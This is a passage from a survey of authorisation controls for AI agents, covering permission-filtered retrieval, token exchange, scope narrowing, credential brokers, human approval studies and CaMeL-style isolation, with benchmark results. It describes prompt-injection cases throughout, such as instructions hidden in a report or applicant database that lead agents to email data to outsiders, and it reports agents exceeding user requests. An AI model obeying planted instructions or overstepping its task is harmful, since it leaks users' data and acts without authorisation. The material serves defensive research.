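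Researchers also look for some problems more than others. A new kind of prompt injection in a famous product attracts more attention than a missing ownership check, which is an old and unexciting bug. CVE coverage is also incomplete. Smith reports that AWS gave Intezer's Kiro finding no CVE.

Breach-notification laws have the opposite effect, because they mostly concern personal data. Meta's total is public because of these laws. They would usually not cover a poisoned wiki page that led an employee to rely on a wrong figure, and the employee might well take it for an ordinary mistake.

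## Evidence on authorisation controls

Better permission checks could have prevented or limited several of those incidents, but researchers have tested some controls much more than others. They have benchmarked permission filters for retrieval and designs that track untrusted data. The support for identity tokens and credential brokers, which feature most in standards work, is almost entirely argument rather than test results.

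### Searching only what the user may read

A retriever ranks text by relevance, regardless of who may read it. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested an index shared by several customers. Without permission checks, 98–100% of their probes retrieved another customer's data. Checking the user's attributes, such as team or role, eliminated the leakage and added negligible delay. They were testing their own design, but the result is easy to believe because a model can't repeat a passage it never receives.

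The permission check can run during the search or after it. Suppose an intern searches a company's index for overtime pay and is allowed to read only one of the five best matches. Filtering after the search leaves that one passage, even if permitted passages ranked sixth and ninth would have helped. Filtering during the search returns the five best permitted passages.

A system that filters afterwards can compensate by fetching more. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, define an inflation factor

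$$\lambda = \left\lceil \frac{\text{chunks in the index}}{\text{chunks the user may read}} \right\rceil$$

and search for $\lambda k$ results instead of $k$. Here $\lambda = 5$, so the system fetches 25 chunks to fill five places. That is enough only on average. If permissions were unrelated to relevance, about 42% of such searches would still find fewer than five permitted chunks. A question about pay would probably do worse, since the most relevant chunks are the ones the intern can't open.

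Developers need to check whether their database filters during the search or afterwards. Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension, saying it can filter during the search, but *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) gives it as an example of filtering afterwards.

Sources also disagree about whether late filtering is safe. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites a test in which late filtering exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing hold that it prevents leaks. The 86.1% may count text that reached the application before the filter ran, which would reconcile the two claims. Even so, a bug in a late filter sends forbidden text to the model.

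The survey also cites a test in which the database enforced permissions on each row, cutting leakage from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, so the better argument for this method is that it still works if a developer leaves a permission check out of the application code.

All these filters depend on accurate permission labels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a policy change means rewriting the labels on every affected chunk, which is how an index becomes outdated. A second check against the file service's current permissions after the search would catch a revocation that the index had missed. It wouldn't remove text already in a conversation, so Arceo and Narsing want the system to check permissions again at every turn.

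Asking a model to judge permissions doesn't solve the labelling problem. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89 for a model that filtered by role. According to the survey, a simple fixed filter scored 0.93–0.94 on the same task.

A semantic cache can bypass the filter because it saves answers and reuses them for similar questions. If a manager asks about salaries and an intern then asks nearly the same thing, a shared cache could return the manager's answer without running a search. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) shows that attackers can also exploit these caches by crafting queries that make them return the wrong response.

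A cache can leak information through response times even if it reveals no text. *Mirage* (2026) describes how an attacker can try many versions of a question and see which one somebody has already asked, because a stored answer arrives in milliseconds. Separate caches for users with different permissions would prevent most of this, but fewer answers would be reused.

Summaries need labels too. Under a cautious rule, a new document inherits the restrictions of everything the model read while writing it. A summary of the travel policy and the payroll would then be as restricted as the payroll, even if it contained no salaries. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) argues that the work of managing these labels has kept these systems out of practical use.

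### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

When the charting server fetches an employee's spreadsheets, the file service should be able to tell that the server is acting for her. OAuth token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, provides a way:

1. The charting server sends the authorisation server the token it received from the assistant, and asks for one that only reads files.
2. The authorisation server issues a new token that names the employee as the subject and the charting server as the actor.
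3. The file service can check both names and record them in its log.

If the charting server calls another service, the next token can list both actors in order. This fixes token passthrough and makes it possible to trace who did what. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) recommends exchanging the token at every trust boundary and narrowing its permissions each time. In its paper on agent identity, approved in March 2026, the Coalition also recommends short-lived tokens bound to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. These recommendations come from practitioners and aren't supported by measurements.

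South and colleagues (2025) propose "authenticated delegation", which extends OAuth in a similar direction. South also worked on the OpenID Foundation's paper on agent identity, which is another proposal. Both proposals would help establish who delegated what to whom, but not whether anyone has misled the agent.

Inckot proposes storing each delegation as a record that the company can cancel, and checking that record, the agent's permissions and the user's permissions on every request.

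Checking every request also matters because agents work fast. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that an expiry time limits how long a revoked token keeps working, but not how much an agent can do with it. An agent making 20 calls a second can make 1,000 more calls with a revoked token that has 50 seconds left. A limit on the number of uses would cap the damage however fast the agent works.

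RFC 8693 can record a chain of actors, but nothing in it makes permissions shrink along the chain. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds a rule for that. A scope consists of permitted resources $R$, action types, data classes and forbidden combinations of actions $X$. When one agent delegates to another, software combines the first agent's scope with the scope set for the second agent's role. For resources and forbidden combinations, the result is

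$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{agent}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{agent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

Action types and data classes follow the same rule as resources. The second agent gets only what both scopes permit and inherits every prohibition. A finance sub-agent that can make payments therefore can't make one for an agent with read-only access. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one agent to the next, which follows almost directly from intersecting the scopes.

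The forbidden combinations address a different failure, in which an agent has permission for each step but reads a confidential file and then sends an email. Muruaga tested this on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attack cases, assuming the model was already following the attacker's instructions. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but did not block 60.4% of the attacks that needed only one harmful action. Removing a single pair of actions from the forbidden list let 39.9% of the thefts succeed, so the protection depends on the list being complete.

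In the AgentDojo benchmark, agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. With the controls in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task less often, by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 if a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval.

### Keeping secrets away from the model

A credential broker holds the long-lived keys and gives an agent a temporary one for each step. In Hartman's design, one component decides whether to approve a request but has no access to the keys. Another issues credentials, but only with a signed approval. An attacker who breaks into only one of them can't both approve a request and fulfil it.

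The broker also plants fake credentials that no legitimate process would use. If a request contains one, the broker revokes all of the agent's access. Routine requests are approved automatically, riskier ones need a person's approval, and destructive ones need a person to confirm with a second authentication factor.

This proposal has no published test. Its benefits are clearest against theft. With a broker, the file that attackers could make Anthropic's GitHub agent read might have held only a key about to expire. The thieves who copied Drift's tokens would have had trouble using them if the tokens had been bound to a key the thieves didn't have. A broker protects much less against misuse, and it puts many keys behind one service, so the separation between its two components has to work.

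### Standards in progress

Token exchange is a finished standard, but most agent-specific work is not. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on agent identity. According to Hartman, the paper lists OAuth, zero-trust architecture and SPIFFE (a system of cryptographic identities for software) as standards under consideration.

Hartman counts more than 20 individual submissions and three working groups in this area at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. In April 2026 Inckot picked out three drafts. One adds OAuth parameters for acting on a user's behalf, another describes a framework for authenticating agents, and the third defines tokens whose permissions can only be narrowed. Drafts at this stage, including the one for Hartman's own broker, do not commit anyone to adopting them.

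The July 2026 version of MCP has firm rules on token audiences and on consent at proxies, but none yet on narrowing a sub-agent's authority. Adoption lags behind the rules. Inckot, whose company sells a product in this area, says 53% of MCP servers still use static API keys, which one of the IETF drafts calls bad practice.

### Tying an action to a request

In a commentary for SC Media, Nik Kale proposes a check that doesn't rely on the model. When the user makes a request, ordinary code creates a signed record containing a fingerprint of the request, the operation it calls for and the session. Each tool then verifies the signature and compares the recorded operation with the one it is about to perform. If the user asked for a summary of a PDF, a call that changes a customer's email address would fail.

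As described, the signed record names an operation but no recipient or amount, so an email to the wrong person could pass unless the developer added those values. Kale also suggests splitting risky actions into a draft and a separate commit step, which checks the session's state and can ask a person. Kale cites one test in which a system that verified before committing cut attack success by more than 22% compared with the best dynamic defences, but the signed record is untested.

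The commit step is often a person clicking "approve", and researchers have now tested how well that works in experiments. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user allows an agent to send only totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file it built earlier from the raw invoices. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

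| What the approval screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but even the best screen let through about a quarter of the unsafe actions. The gain from stating the combined effect is less certain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. In cases that depended on several earlier steps, the two fuller screens each let through 7 of 30.

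The software behind the last screen did better when it blocked actions itself. In a separate test with one agent, it reduced the share of unsafe effects that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%, but interfered slightly with legitimate tasks.

Asking people for approval less often may not help them block actions they didn't authorise. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these, while those who first set standing rules for categories such as spending and deleting blocked about 40%.

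The rules did little because people set 114 of 140 to "ask", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who saw every prompt approved a smaller share, which doesn't fit the simple idea that fewer prompts lead to more careful decisions. Yan recruited some of the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. The unrequested actions were also ordinary overreach, such as buying a lounge pass, and involved no attacker.

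Eighteen prompts are probably too few to produce much fatigue. Better evidence comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often approval prevents damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving requests more because they are tired and under pressure to deliver than because they trust the agent. Repeated approvals may therefore be a poor reason for a product to widen an agent's permissions.

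### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps planted instructions away from the model that plans the tool calls. This privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets which tools to call and in what order. A second, quarantined model reads emails and documents but can't call tools. Special software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every call.

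If an employee asks for a summary of a report to be sent to her manager, the program fetches the report, has the quarantined model summarise it, and sends the result to the manager. An instruction hidden in the report can't add another email, because the program is written before the report is fetched. It can still distort the summary or determine which of the program's existing branches runs, such as "if the report is late, notify the team".

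Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, compared CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Progent (rules on tools and their arguments) | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

Other tests also found that CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks but fails many tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 37.5% of the banking tasks with its policies switched on. These results contradict an earlier review, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. However, all three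 low figures come from researchers presenting rival systems, and CaMeL is sensitive to setup. For example, its planner has to know the format of each tool's output in advance.

The loss in task success also depends on the model. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks that several agents do together. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, evidently because better planners need to see less of the data.

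Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in the guarantee. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treat the database text as data. The coordinating agent then includes the summary in its request to a notification agent, which treats that request as its user's and emails the data to the outsider, even though each agent has CaMeL's protection. They prove, under mild assumptions, that any such hierarchy of agents with an untrusted source has this weakness.

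One proposed fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the separate channels. The fix reduced task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points, or by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

Kairos is more permissive. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and holds back uncertain file changes and network requests while the agent keeps working. A second model then decides whether to release them, taking into account what happened next. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything uncertain, task completion fell from 85.1% to 42.7% with no measurable gain in security.

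That second model reads untrusted text too, so it can be misled. Attacks adapted to Kairos succeeded 8.8% of the time on another benchmark, mostly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so they don't test the virtual machine. Kairos also assumes that a misled agent won't disguise the data it sends out.

### Narrow permissions or broad access

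Muruaga argues for fixing authorisation first, because an agent that can't send external email can't leak documents that way, even if its model is manipulated. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence, but those attacks weren't adapted to the model, so the result doesn't show that better models will make these controls unnecessary. Muruaga cites a larger contest with 272,000 attacks, in which attacks succeeded against all 13 frontier models at rates of 0.5–8.5%.

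The argument against these controls is that an agent is useful because it can read widely, run code and reach the network. In support of this, the strict version of Kairos halved the number of tasks completed. Open-ended tasks are harder still, and on a benchmark of them the ordinary version completed 37.1% under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. Somebody also has to write the policies, and Muruaga needed eight classes of action and 15 forbidden combinations for AgentDojo's 32 office tools.

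These drawbacks don't apply equally to every control. Filtering a search by the user's permissions, or refusing a token meant for another service, removes access that the request was never entitled to. Arceo and Narsing measured almost no delay from the filtering, and a company has little reason to postpone either control. The drawbacks are greater for controls that must judge whether a permitted action fits the task, and these controls are weakest when the task is to follow a document's instructions. For example, if an employee tells her assistant to handle whatever is in the support queue, an attacker's ticket in that queue is part of the assigned task.
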